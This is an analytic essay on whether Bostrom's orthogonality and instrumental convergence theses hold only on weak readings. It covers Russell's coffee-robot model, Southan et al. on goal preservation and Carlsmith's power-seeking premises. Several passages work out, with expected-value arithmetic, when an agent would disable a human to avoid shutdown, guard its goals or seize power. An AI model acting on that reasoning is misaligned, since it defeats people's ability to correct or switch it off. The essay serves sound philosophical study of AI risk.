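# Are Orthogonality and Instrumental Convergence Robust, or True Only on Weak Readings?

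## What do the two theses say?

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis are claims about artificial agents that are very good at achieving their goals. The first is about what goals such agents could have, and the second is about what they would have reason to do in pursuit of almost any goal. Nick Bostrom named both theses and gave them their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They have since served as premises in a well-known argument that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably large and permanent loss. People who accept that argument often treat the theses as close to undeniable. Critics reply that the undeniable readings are too weak to support the argument, and that nobody has established the stronger readings it needs. Judging this dispute requires the exact wording of the theses and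 definitions of a few terms.

### Goals and intelligence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. Filing a tax return is one of Bostrom's examples of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone cares about tax returns as such, but people with very different lives all have reason to file one, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of whatever they do care about.

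Humans tend to share many final goals, including survival, but Bostrom warns against expecting the same of machines. An artificial agent's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The examples are deliberately silly, to keep readers from attributing human motives to the agent.

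Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom and good values. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build more into it. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, which is all that "intelligence" requires here. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being who grasped them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan brilliantly. Bostrom uses the narrow sense because he wants to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and a system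 that a philosopher would judge unreasonable can still have enormous effects on the world.

### The orthogonality thesis

In the first thesis, orthogonality, Bostrom claims that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a logically possible agent.

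The "more or less" covers exceptions that Bostrom lists. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. An agent arguably doesn't "have" a goal unless the goal is properly connected to its decision-making, which may also take some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence.

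A natural objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then want it. This does not follow on David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom says that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong. It would be enough if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs about the good might prompt it to do.

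Stuart Armstrong wrote the best-known early defence of the orthogonality thesis, *General purpose intelligence*. He starts by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally, and sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be an idiot!") and goals too complex for any agent to use. He then defends the claim that "high-intelligence agents can exist" with more or less any other final goal, although his abstract introduces Bostrom's idea as one of goals and intelligence being "independent", which sounds like a stronger claim. Armstrong argues in three steps that such agents could exist in theory, that humans who could build human-level AI could build it with any goal, and that the same holds for any superintelligence humans could directly or indirectly build. Bostrom slightly revised the wording of the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Weak Is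 the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post comparing the two versions, points out that the book no longer calls the constraints on possible agents "weak". The book's version also omits the phrase "freely vary".

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Even if final goals could be nearly anything, Bostrom thinks there are several ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. We might know what goal its designers successfully gave it, or that it began as a copy of a human mind and kept that person's motives. The second thesis applies when we know almost nothing about the agent's final goals.

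Bostrom writes that some instrumental values are convergent in the sense that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He infers a claim about how agents will behave from a claim about which means are useful to them. Someone could accept the claim about usefulness and still want an argument for the claim about behaviour.

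Bostrom discusses five such values.

- **Self-preservation.** If a goal reaches into the future, an agent can usually do more for it by still being around.
- **Goal-content integrity**, or keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent that still wants paperclips next year will make paperclips next year. Bostrom considers this in a sense more basic than survival, since a software agent that can copy itself has little need to preserve any particular copy.
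- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning tends to mean better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- **Resource acquisition.** Given mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom attaches exceptions to most of these instrumental goals. An agent might rewrite its own final goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever itself. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, which settles on a rock and digests part of its own brain. An agent without cheap technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may not benefit from gathering more resources.

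Bostrom extends the case for acquiring resources even to agents whose goals look modest. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the best average outcome by its own scoring, weighted by probability. If its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then count them repeatedly to become more confident that there really are 32, and it could gather more resources to run more checks. Each check would be worth less than the last, but Bostrom argues that the agent would keep going as long as no alternative had higher expected utility.

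Steve Omohundro (2007) described instrumental convergence before it had that name. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected systems to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, a list that overlaps considerably with Bostrom's.

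Omohundro's example at that conference was a chess robot (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). He argued that a system that can change itself has reason to get better at its task, since it will benefit from the improvement from then on. It also has reason to remove flaws in its own preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by his own lights. A system that removed all such flaws would act like the rational agent of economics, trying to maximise a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). It would then guard that function, because a robot that stops valuing chess will play less of it. It would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It would also take resources without caring, by default, whom it hurt. Unless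 its designers were very careful, Omohundro said, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro later reduced each drive to a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), published on his site, Self-Aware Systems. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. Bostrom says his paper has the same underlying idea as Omohundro's, but he dropped the word "drive". To him it suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists, and people can have an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling that tug.

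Much of the later debate is about "power-seeking", though power is not one of Bostrom's five values. The term is a collective name for several subgoals. For example, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to subgoals such as self-preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition. Power here broadly means the ability to achieve whatever goals one may have.

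### From the theses to catastrophe

The informal argument starts from the assumption that people build a system far more capable than they are. By the orthogonality thesis, its capability does not guarantee that its final goals are good. They may be misaligned, meaning undesirable to humans or unintended by them. By the instrumental convergence thesis, a system with a bad goal still has reason to stay switched on, keep its goal and gather resources. Humans can interfere with this, and, as Bostrom observes in a footnote, they are also physical resources. So a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi might cooperate with people for years, as long as cooperation yields the most decimals, and turn on them once it expects more decimals without them. If it is capable enough, it succeeds, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. The argument also requires that someone builds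 and deploys such a system, that the system wins, and that its winning is a catastrophe, and neither thesis establishes any of these. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from a six-premise version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

### Analytic truths and motte-and-bailey doctrines

Two philosophical terms come up often in arguments about the theses. The first is "analytic". A statement is analytic if it is true in virtue of the meanings of its words. For example, "Every bachelor is unmarried" is analytic because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. "Most bachelors rent their homes" is not analytic, since we would have to survey bachelors to find out whether it is true.

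The second is "motte-and-bailey", a label from Nicholas Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The motte of a medieval castle was a stone tower on a mound, safe but unpleasant to live in. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, which could not be held against a serious attack. People lived in the bailey, withdrew to the motte when attacked, and returned once the attackers gave up. Shackel saw the same pattern in the way some people defend ideas. Suppose a shopkeeper tells customers that his herbal tea cures colds. When a doctor objects, he retreats to the motte and says he only meant that a hot drink is soothing when you're ill. After the doctor leaves, he returns to the bailey and tells customers again that the tea cures colds.

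Shackel applied the label to postmodernist philosophers, but it is now used far more widely. In a later post on the Practical Ethics blog, he clarified that a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, or body of claims, and that the fallacy is to offer arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey. He also rejected the defence that different people hold the two positions. If they all profess the same doctrine, he thinks, the criticism can still be fair, because some of them may be advancing the bailey while others defend the motte. This matters here because the theses have many defenders, who don't all use the same words.

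### The readings

The weak reading of a thesis is the one hardest to deny, and the strong reading is the one that would directly support the argument for catastrophe. The names in the bottom row of the table are Thorstad's.

| Thesis | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | **Possibility reading:** for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. | **Independence reading:** an agent's intelligence tells us almost nothing about which goals it is likely to have. |
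| Instrumental convergence | **Goal Realization:** certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. | **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means to a degree that, if successful, permanently disempowers humanity. |

Human height and weight illustrate the difference between the two readings in the top row. Nearly every combination of height and weight is possible, but height is still a decent guide to weight. Similarly, a graph of possible agents could have something at almost every point even if the agents people actually build cluster in one corner.

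The bottom row contains an intermediate claim, which Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue the means in question. This is roughly the part of Bostrom's sentence after "implying". The claim doesn't specify how far the agents would go to get these means; most people, for example, pursue money, but very few rob banks for it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also distinguishes a weak and a "strong form" of orthogonality, in the entry *Orthogonality Thesis* on the reference site Arbital, but his strong form differs from the independence reading. Suppose aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Yudkowsky's strong form is that an agent that wants paperclips without being paid need not be any more complicated or defective than we would be in that situation.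 Its goal adds no difficulty beyond that of figuring out how to make paperclips. This report calls this the no-extra-difficulty form. It is stronger than the possibility reading, since an agent might be possible but still have to be twisted or inefficient in some way. But it is a claim about the space of possible designs, and the Arbital entry explicitly leaves open whether any human researcher would want to build such an agent.

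## Are the weak readings true by definition?

There is a quick argument that the possibility reading is true by definition. Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers skill at planning but not what the plans are for. So "a superb planner that wants only paperclips" contains no contradiction, which makes it logically possible. A similar argument applies to Goal Realization. A useful means to a goal is, by definition, something that makes the goal more likely, so if money or better technology would help an agent, it would raise the agent's chances of achieving its goal.

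Both arguments are too quick. A definition can leave out a property that everything meeting the definition has. The definition of an equilateral triangle mentions only its sides, yet every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles. Great skill at planning might likewise always come with good goals. That may be a strange idea, but Bostrom's definition alone can't rule it out. The argument for Goal Realization is conditional, and whether money or technology would help agents with a wide range of goals depends on the goals and on the world the agents live in.

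Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that he means the orthogonality thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". So it needs an argument, and his best-known one is about aliens who pay for paperclips.

### Paid to make paperclips

Suppose the aliens pay a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. To earn it, people would have to estimate how many paperclips a given plan would produce and look for plans that produce many. These are ordinary questions about steel, factories and shipping. People would also keep producing food and other necessities, since they couldn't make paperclips while starving. They might even fund basic physics if they expected it to lead to better factories.

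People ask these questions because of the money, but the money doesn't help them find the answers. The price of steel is the same whether someone wants paperclips in order to get rich or just wants paperclips. So if we replace the paid mind's goal of wealth with paperclips, it still faces the same questions with the same abilities, and it is now an intelligent agent whose final goal is paperclips. Arbital gives an everyday version of this step, in which fetching milk from the refrigerator because you want to drink it isn't much harder than fetching it because you want to have fetched it.

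The argument covers only goals that people could make progress on for pay. Nobody could earn a fee for making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or for making a cryptographic code computed from the exact state of the universe come out as zero, though the second goal isn't contradictory. Yudkowsky excludes such goals, which is one way to spell out Bostrom's "more or less any final goal". He also claims only that some possible agent has each goal, and he doesn't think every design can hold every goal. For example, AIXI-tl is a theoretical agent that cares about a reward signal it receives through its senses, and it would be hard to make it care about diamonds in the outside world.

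The doubtful step is replacing a person who makes paperclips for money with a mind that wants only paperclips. The person has the rest of her mind intact and knows what the money is for. The other mind might notice that wanting only paperclips is pointless. Perhaps it could keep wanting them only if it had a blind spot that also made it worse at thinking about other things. Yudkowsky says his no-extra-difficulty form would then be false. The possibility reading could still be true if the damaged mind were clever enough to count as highly intelligent.

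Better evidence for the possibility reading comes from agents that theorists can write down as formulas. Such an agent takes whichever policy has the highest expected score, and the formula works equally well whether the score counts paperclips or happy lives. The possibility reading is therefore true of these agents. They are impractical, though, because they have to be larger than the environments they act in. The simplest ones also can't modify themselves, so they never have to decide whether to change their goals. According to Arbital, by early 2017 researchers had designs for agents that do reason about themselves, though the computing time was roughly doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential) in the size of the statements the agents reason about. Someone could still deny the possibility reading by claiming that every attempt to make these designs practical will work for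 kind goals and fail for paperclips, but it's hard to see why that would happen.

Another argument appeals to the number of possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and it would be surprising if none of them wanted paperclips. But the same argument works for nearly any property, including believing that 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind is probably possible, but we would expect it to be bad at building bridges. Yudkowsky accepts that, for a sceptic, the argument supports at best an "Ultraweak" version of orthogonality. He thinks the comparison with arithmetic otherwise fails, because a mind that gets its sums wrong will make wrong predictions, whereas a mind that wants paperclips can know as well as we do what scientific research is good for.

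How safe the possibility reading is also depends on what "possible" means. Yudkowsky gave the thesis 99%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments on the entry. Christiano thought 99% was "clearly crazy" if "can exist" means physically possible and the agent has to be as efficient as any mind could be. If the agent only had to be half as efficient, he would go as high as "very likely". He also thought that if efficient minds couldn't have some goal, it was much more likely to be human values than paperclips, so a failure of orthogonality would probably be bad news. These doubts apply to any version of the thesis that says someone could build the agent, but not to the possibility reading as Bostrom states it, because he claims only logical possibility.

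### Would a clever mind see that paperclips are pointless?

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose it is true, and that pain is bad and paperclips are worthless. An AI that could outwit all of humanity would have to know a great deal of mathematics, and it would know more about human moral philosophy than any philosopher, if only to manipulate people. It would be odd if such a mind failed to notice that its own goal was worthless. If moral beliefs also motivate whoever holds them, the AI would then give up paperclips and pursue something better. Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays seems to support this, because many people feel that he is making a mistake and that he would start to care if he thought about it hard enough.

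A realist who argues this way won't be persuaded by our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker. We can also imagine a brilliant scientist who is right about everything except evolution, and a few clever people are creationists. But we wouldn't expect a mind thousands of times better than ours at reasoning to be a creationist.

The comparison also shows a limit of the argument, because a superintelligent creationist is very unlikely but not impossible. Most of what the realist says is about what intelligent minds would probably want, so it threatens the independence reading more than the possibility reading. To refute the possibility reading, the realist has to say that no mind could be highly intelligent without understanding what is good, and that no mind could understand what is good without wanting to pursue it. Yudkowsky calls the view that moral understanding would motivate any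 mind "universalist moral internalism". He thinks that most philosophers who call themselves internalists hold the milder view that when I call an action right, part of what I am saying is that it motivates me. Their view allows for a paperclip maker that never sincerely calls anything right.

Moral realism by itself doesn't establish that intelligent minds will find the moral truth. An agent could start from bad moral premises, remove every contradiction it found, and end up with a consistent set of false moral beliefs. Realists can answer that good reasoning does more than make beliefs consistent, and that people sometimes just come to see that a thing isn't worth pursuing. That may well be true of people, but the dispute is about whether it is true of every possible reasoner.

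Bostrom replies that a strong enough desire could override moral beliefs. A realist can object that humans have overcome some strong evolved desires by thinking about them. But humans do this only some of the time, and to refute the possibility reading, the realist must show that every possible mind would do it.

Yudkowsky replies that the paperclip maker needn't have any opinion about what is good. It asks how many paperclips each action would lead to, a factual question like how much rain will fall tomorrow. It can predict exactly what people would say about right and wrong and use those predictions to make more paperclips. It can take a person apart for materials without disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it never considers that question.

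A philosopher could insist that such an agent doesn't truly understand morality, or that it isn't really intelligent because its ends are unreasonable. Yudkowsky answers on Arbital that if the agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, then the choice of word makes no difference to what it can do. So to say anything about the danger, a realist has to claim that the paperclip maker would be worse at a practical skill, such as engineering or long-term planning. That would be an interesting discovery, but nobody has explained which skill would suffer or why.

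The possibility reading isn't true by definition, because it can still be denied coherently. If "intelligence" has Bostrom's narrow sense and "possible" means only logically possible, the agents that theorists have written down as formulas come close to proving it. If "intelligence" includes moral insight, or "possible" means that someone could build such an agent, the reading becomes a substantive claim. It's probably still true, but people can disagree about it without being confused.

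### Two senses of "intelligence"

Some critics accept orthogonality in the narrow sense but object to how its defenders use it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument for existential risk to two premises. The first is the "singularity claim" that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the singularity claim is plausible only for "general intelligence", the broad human kind, which includes the ability to think about one's own goals, while orthogonality is plausible only for "instrumental intelligence", which is skill at finding means to an end.

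If a word changes its meaning between two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes its meaning in this way, and that at least one premise is false if the word has a single meaning throughout.

One reply is to use "instrumental intelligence" throughout and argue that it is enough for humans to lose control of AI. Chess engines beat every human player without having any view about whether chess is worth playing. A single system with the same degree of skill at persuasion, hacking, engineering and business would be very hard to control, whether or not it could examine its own goals.

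Müller and Cannon could answer that no system could be that good at everything without being able to think about its goals, since a general thinker can think about goals too. That seems right, but an agent can think about a goal without giving it up. Most parents can reflect on the fact that evolution made them love their children, and they go on loving them. An agent also needs some standard for judging whether its goal is worth keeping, and that standard might be the goal itself. To show that an agent able to reflect on its goal would give it up, Müller and Cannon would need something like the realist's claim about how moral understanding affects a mind.

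Their objection does mean that anyone who defends orthogonality with a narrow definition of intelligence has to keep that definition for the rest of the argument for catastrophe. They then have to show that a system with that kind of intelligence could escape human control, and orthogonality doesn't help them show this.

### The coffee robot

The best-known public argument about the weak reading of instrumental convergence took place on Facebook in 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said that evolution gave humans a survival instinct, but AI never needed to evolve. When LeCun shared the piece, a reader objected that an AI wouldn't need such an instinct to seek power and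 survival, because both are useful for almost any goal. Several leading researchers joined in, and someone later copied their comments into a post called *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, answered LeCun with an example of a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice with states, actions, transitions between states and a reward for each state. In it, a robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal solution necessarily includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred, survival instinct or desire for power. He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

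A numerical example shows why he is right about his model. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. If the robot ignores the button, its expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it presses the button, it is certain to get the coffee, so its expected value is 1. Pressing the button doesn't reduce this value, so the robot presses it. It would do so however small the risk, since even a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off would lower the expected value of ignoring the button to 0.999999.

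Zador questioned whether this is the optimal solution. He argued that killing people is risky, because other people may retaliate or build robots just to protect humans. And if the robot were powerful enough not to worry about retaliation, it could also keep itself safe in endless other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that this was like saying that 2 + 2 isn't 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had described a particular MDP, and in that MDP switching off the human is optimal. Zador responded that 642 and −638 is a correct answer if you ask for two numbers that add up to 4, but not a natural or likely one.

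Russell and Zador were mostly answering different questions. Russell had shown that a goal as harmless as fetching coffee can give a robot a reason to disable someone, and Zador wanted to know how often the world resembles the model in which this happens. The force field is a poor counterexample to Goal Realization, because a robot that shields its off switch is preserving itself to help it fetch the coffee. Russell pointed out that people also don't want a robot that nobody can switch off.

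### Changing the example

Russell's result depends on pressing the button having no downside for the robot. Suppose instead that pressing it takes one step, and that the robot has a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward one step later is worth 95% as much to it. Pressing the button guarantees the coffee but delays it, which makes it worth 0.95, while going straight for the coffee is worth 0.99 because there is a 1% risk of shutdown. The robot therefore leaves the human alone. It would do better to press the button only if the risk of shutdown were more than 5%.

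LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Suppose they subtract something from the robot's reward if it harms the human. With a 1% risk of shutdown, pressing the free button gains the robot only 0.01, so any larger penalty is enough to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more generally that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its final goals taken together. A robot that wants coffee and also wants people to be all right has a reason to survive and a reason not to hurt anyone to do so.

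Retaliation works similarly. Suppose that if the robot presses the button, there is a 2% chance that other people stop it before it gets the coffee, and if it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that it is shut down first. Its chance of getting the coffee is then 98% if it presses and 99% if it doesn't. Pressing improves its chances only when retaliation is less likely than shutdown.

We can put these together. Let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off, q the chance of retaliation, c the penalty for harm and γ the discount. The robot does better by pressing the button when

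γ(1 − q) − c > 1 − p.

With a discount of 0.95, a 2% chance of retaliation and a penalty of 0.01, the left side is 0.921. A robot that faces a 1% risk of shutdown won't press, since 0.99 is larger, but one that faces a 10% risk will, since 0.90 is smaller. So the reason to resist shutdown remains despite costs like these, but the risk has to pass a threshold.

The threshold also depends on how much the robot still has to do. LeCun said that the robot loses its interest in surviving once it has brought the coffee, so you can then turn it off. He is right about the one-cup example. But suppose the robot has to bring one cup a day for a hundred days, with a 1% risk each day that someone switches it off for good, and with no discounting. If it does nothing about the risk, it can expect to deliver 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ cups, which is about 63. If a single press of the button removes the risk,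 it delivers all 100. Pressing the button is then worth about 37 cups, so neither a penalty of 0.01 nor a penalty of 10 will stop the robot from pressing it.

The robot's model of the world must also include the switch and the button, and the robot must plan far enough ahead to use them. A robot vacuum cleaner that only chooses which way to steer won't guard its off switch, because its model doesn't include one.

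LeCun and Russell also disagreed about whether people would get the safeguards right. LeCun compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. He thought people could simply change a machine's objective when problems appeared, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system and had needed to change it. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because he thought societies manage everything by noticing bad side effects and correcting them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio summed up the disagreement as being about whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell wasn't. Facts about a toy MDP can't settle whether people can handle misaligned values.

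Suppose that an agent maximises expected reward and can earn it only while running, and that someone might switch it off before it has finished. Suppose also that it knows a way to remove this risk without giving up anything it cares about or creating an equal or greater risk. Then it follows by arithmetic that removing the risk is better for it than leaving things alone. But according to Goal Realization, something like this holds for a wide range of goals and situations, and that is a claim about the world. The evidence for it is mostly the everyday experience that staying alive and having money help people with most projects, though not all. Alexander Turner and colleagues later tried to prove that similar results hold for most goals in a large class of MDPs, and not just in one chosen to make a point.

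The phrase "increase the chances" also depends on what an action is compared with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some alternative would. Pressing the button makes coffee more likely than ignoring the human does, but it might not make coffee any more likely than asking the human to leave the switch alone. Sharadin considers this kind of account and a rival one, on which promoting a goal depends on how well an action fits it, and finds that neither supports the version of the thesis that should frighten people.

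Russell's robot also presses the button only because it is assumed to be optimal, which means it always does whatever is best for its goal. This assumption takes the example from Goal Realization to what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit. An agent that often settles for a good enough option might never press the button.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Goal preservation, another item on Bostrom's list, looks like an even safer claim than self-preservation. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He will refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and can see that more will die if he takes it. Yudkowsky uses this example on Arbital to argue that a paperclip maker will guard its goal, much as Omohundro's chess robot does. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the strictest form of the argument, which is that a system whose only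 goal is to maximise its utility function will never knowingly choose an action that alters the function.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to your ends) from ends-rationality (choosing your ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality, because Bostrom doesn't want to assume that the agent has sensible ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't, by doing so, fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

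In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. It's hard to say when she was irrational. On Monday night there was no cake, so she didn't fail to eat any. On Tuesday she failed to eat some, but by then she no longer had the goal. Southan and co-authors claim that an agent that drops a goal needn't be making any mistake about means. They aren't predicting that AIs will drop their goals, and they can accept that keeping a goal usually makes you more likely to achieve it.

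The natural reply is that Ronya was irrational on Monday night. She still had the goal then, and she could see that dropping it would lead her to turn down cake. Keeping the goal was a necessary means to achieving it, and she chose to drop it. On this view, means-irrationality is knowingly failing to take the means to a goal you have now, even if the bad result comes later. If I want to catch a train tomorrow morning and deliberately break my alarm clock tonight, I am being irrational tonight.

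Southan, Ward and Semler agree about cases like the alarm clock. They say it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means you'll need, but that getting rid of the goal itself is different. If I break the clock, I will still want to catch the train when I miss it, whereas when Ronya turns down the cake, she has no goal left to fail at.

Let V₀ be the scoring rule the agent has today, and Vₜ the rule it has on day t. An agent that maximises the sum of V₀ over all future days judges the whole future by today's goal. If Ronya is like this, she compares no refused cakes with one refused cake, and she keeps her goal. An agent that maximises the sum of Vₜ judges each day by the goal it has on that day. It has no reason to protect its present goal, and would swap it for one that is trivial to satisfy. Southan and colleagues don't claim that agents maximise this second sum. They think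 that when Ronya judges the future on Monday, she can count Tuesday's refusal as irrelevant because she won't have the goal then. Critics think that if she does this, she doesn't really have the goal on Monday.

I don't see how the concept of rationality alone could settle this, because it depends on what kind of goal the agent has. Some human goals are like Ronya's. If you plan to watch a film tonight and lose interest by the afternoon, nothing has gone wrong. Other goals are about how the world turns out, whether or not you still care when the time comes. A father who wants his daughter to be safe next year won't take a pill that would make him indifferent to her, even if he knows he would feel fine afterwards.

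For an agent that maximises the sum of V₀, goal preservation is as certain as the coffee result, apart from exceptions like the ones Bostrom lists. For an agent with goals like Ronya's, it doesn't follow. The other instrumental goals look less secure as well, since an agent that can drop a goal without making a mistake can also drop it when gathering the resources becomes too much trouble. Bostrom wanted a thesis that would apply to agents we know almost nothing about, but to apply this part of it, we have to know whether the agent's goals are more like wanting to see a film or wanting a child to be safe.

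## How strong must the theses be to support catastrophe?

The possibility reading and Goal Realization could both be true even if no AI ever harmed anyone. The case for catastrophe also requires arguing that people will build agents with dangerous goals and that those agents will seek power at humanity's expense. Thorstad considers the six-premise argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) the leading version of that case.

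### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they accurately model what gaining power over people would lead to. His premises are about the years up to 2070. The short labels are Thorstad's.

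| Premise | Claim | Thesis it leans on |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Neither |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Neither |
| Alignment Difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | Convergence, with orthogonality in the background |
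| Power-Seeking | Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways with large effects, say over $1 trillion of damage. | Convergence |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | Convergence, in its strong reading |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | Possibly orthogonality |

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith first estimated it at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He later shortened the report into a chapter, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, for an Oxford University Press collection, and Thorstad takes the premises from that chapter.

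Thorstad identifies Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking as the premises that people defend by appealing to convergence. They defend Power-Seeking by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty by arguing that useful goals for which power wouldn't be valuable are hard to find.

The six premises do not include the orthogonality thesis. Bales and colleagues use it to answer the objection that AI systems as clever as people might come to have motives like ours, making dangerous power-seeking rare. The possibility reading implies only that such systems needn't come to share our motives. A defender of Alignment Difficulty has to show that nobody can count on them doing so, and the independence reading would be much more useful for that. Orthogonality may also matter to the last premise. If cleverer systems tended to have better goals, a future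 they controlled might be good. Thorstad mentions that one possible ground for denying Catastrophe is that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

### What Carlsmith predicts

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is narrower than Bostrom's, because it covers only systems whose objectives are already flawed. He expects that if such a system plans strategically in pursuit of those objectives, it will by default be disposed to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. He says power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", but treats his prediction about behaviour as an empirical claim that could be false.

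Carlsmith illustrates how it could be false with an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objective leads it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. That may do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to gain control of anything. Carlsmith thinks that even a strategically capable version might stay like this. Its training might have left it with a habit of never considering plans that involve seeking power, though he doubts that this would be easy to achieve, since the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was well placed to notice. Or it might consider such plans and rate them badly, but he thinks building a system like that is probably about as hard as giving a system good objectives in general.

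The prediction is also weaker than it sounds because Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" only if no physically possible input would lead it to misbehave because of its objectives. A system can therefore fall short because it would seek power in a situation that never arises. For example, an AI that would seize the grid only if someone gave it the passwords to every power station in the country on the same day might run harmlessly for decades. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires systems that seek power in situations they actually encounter.

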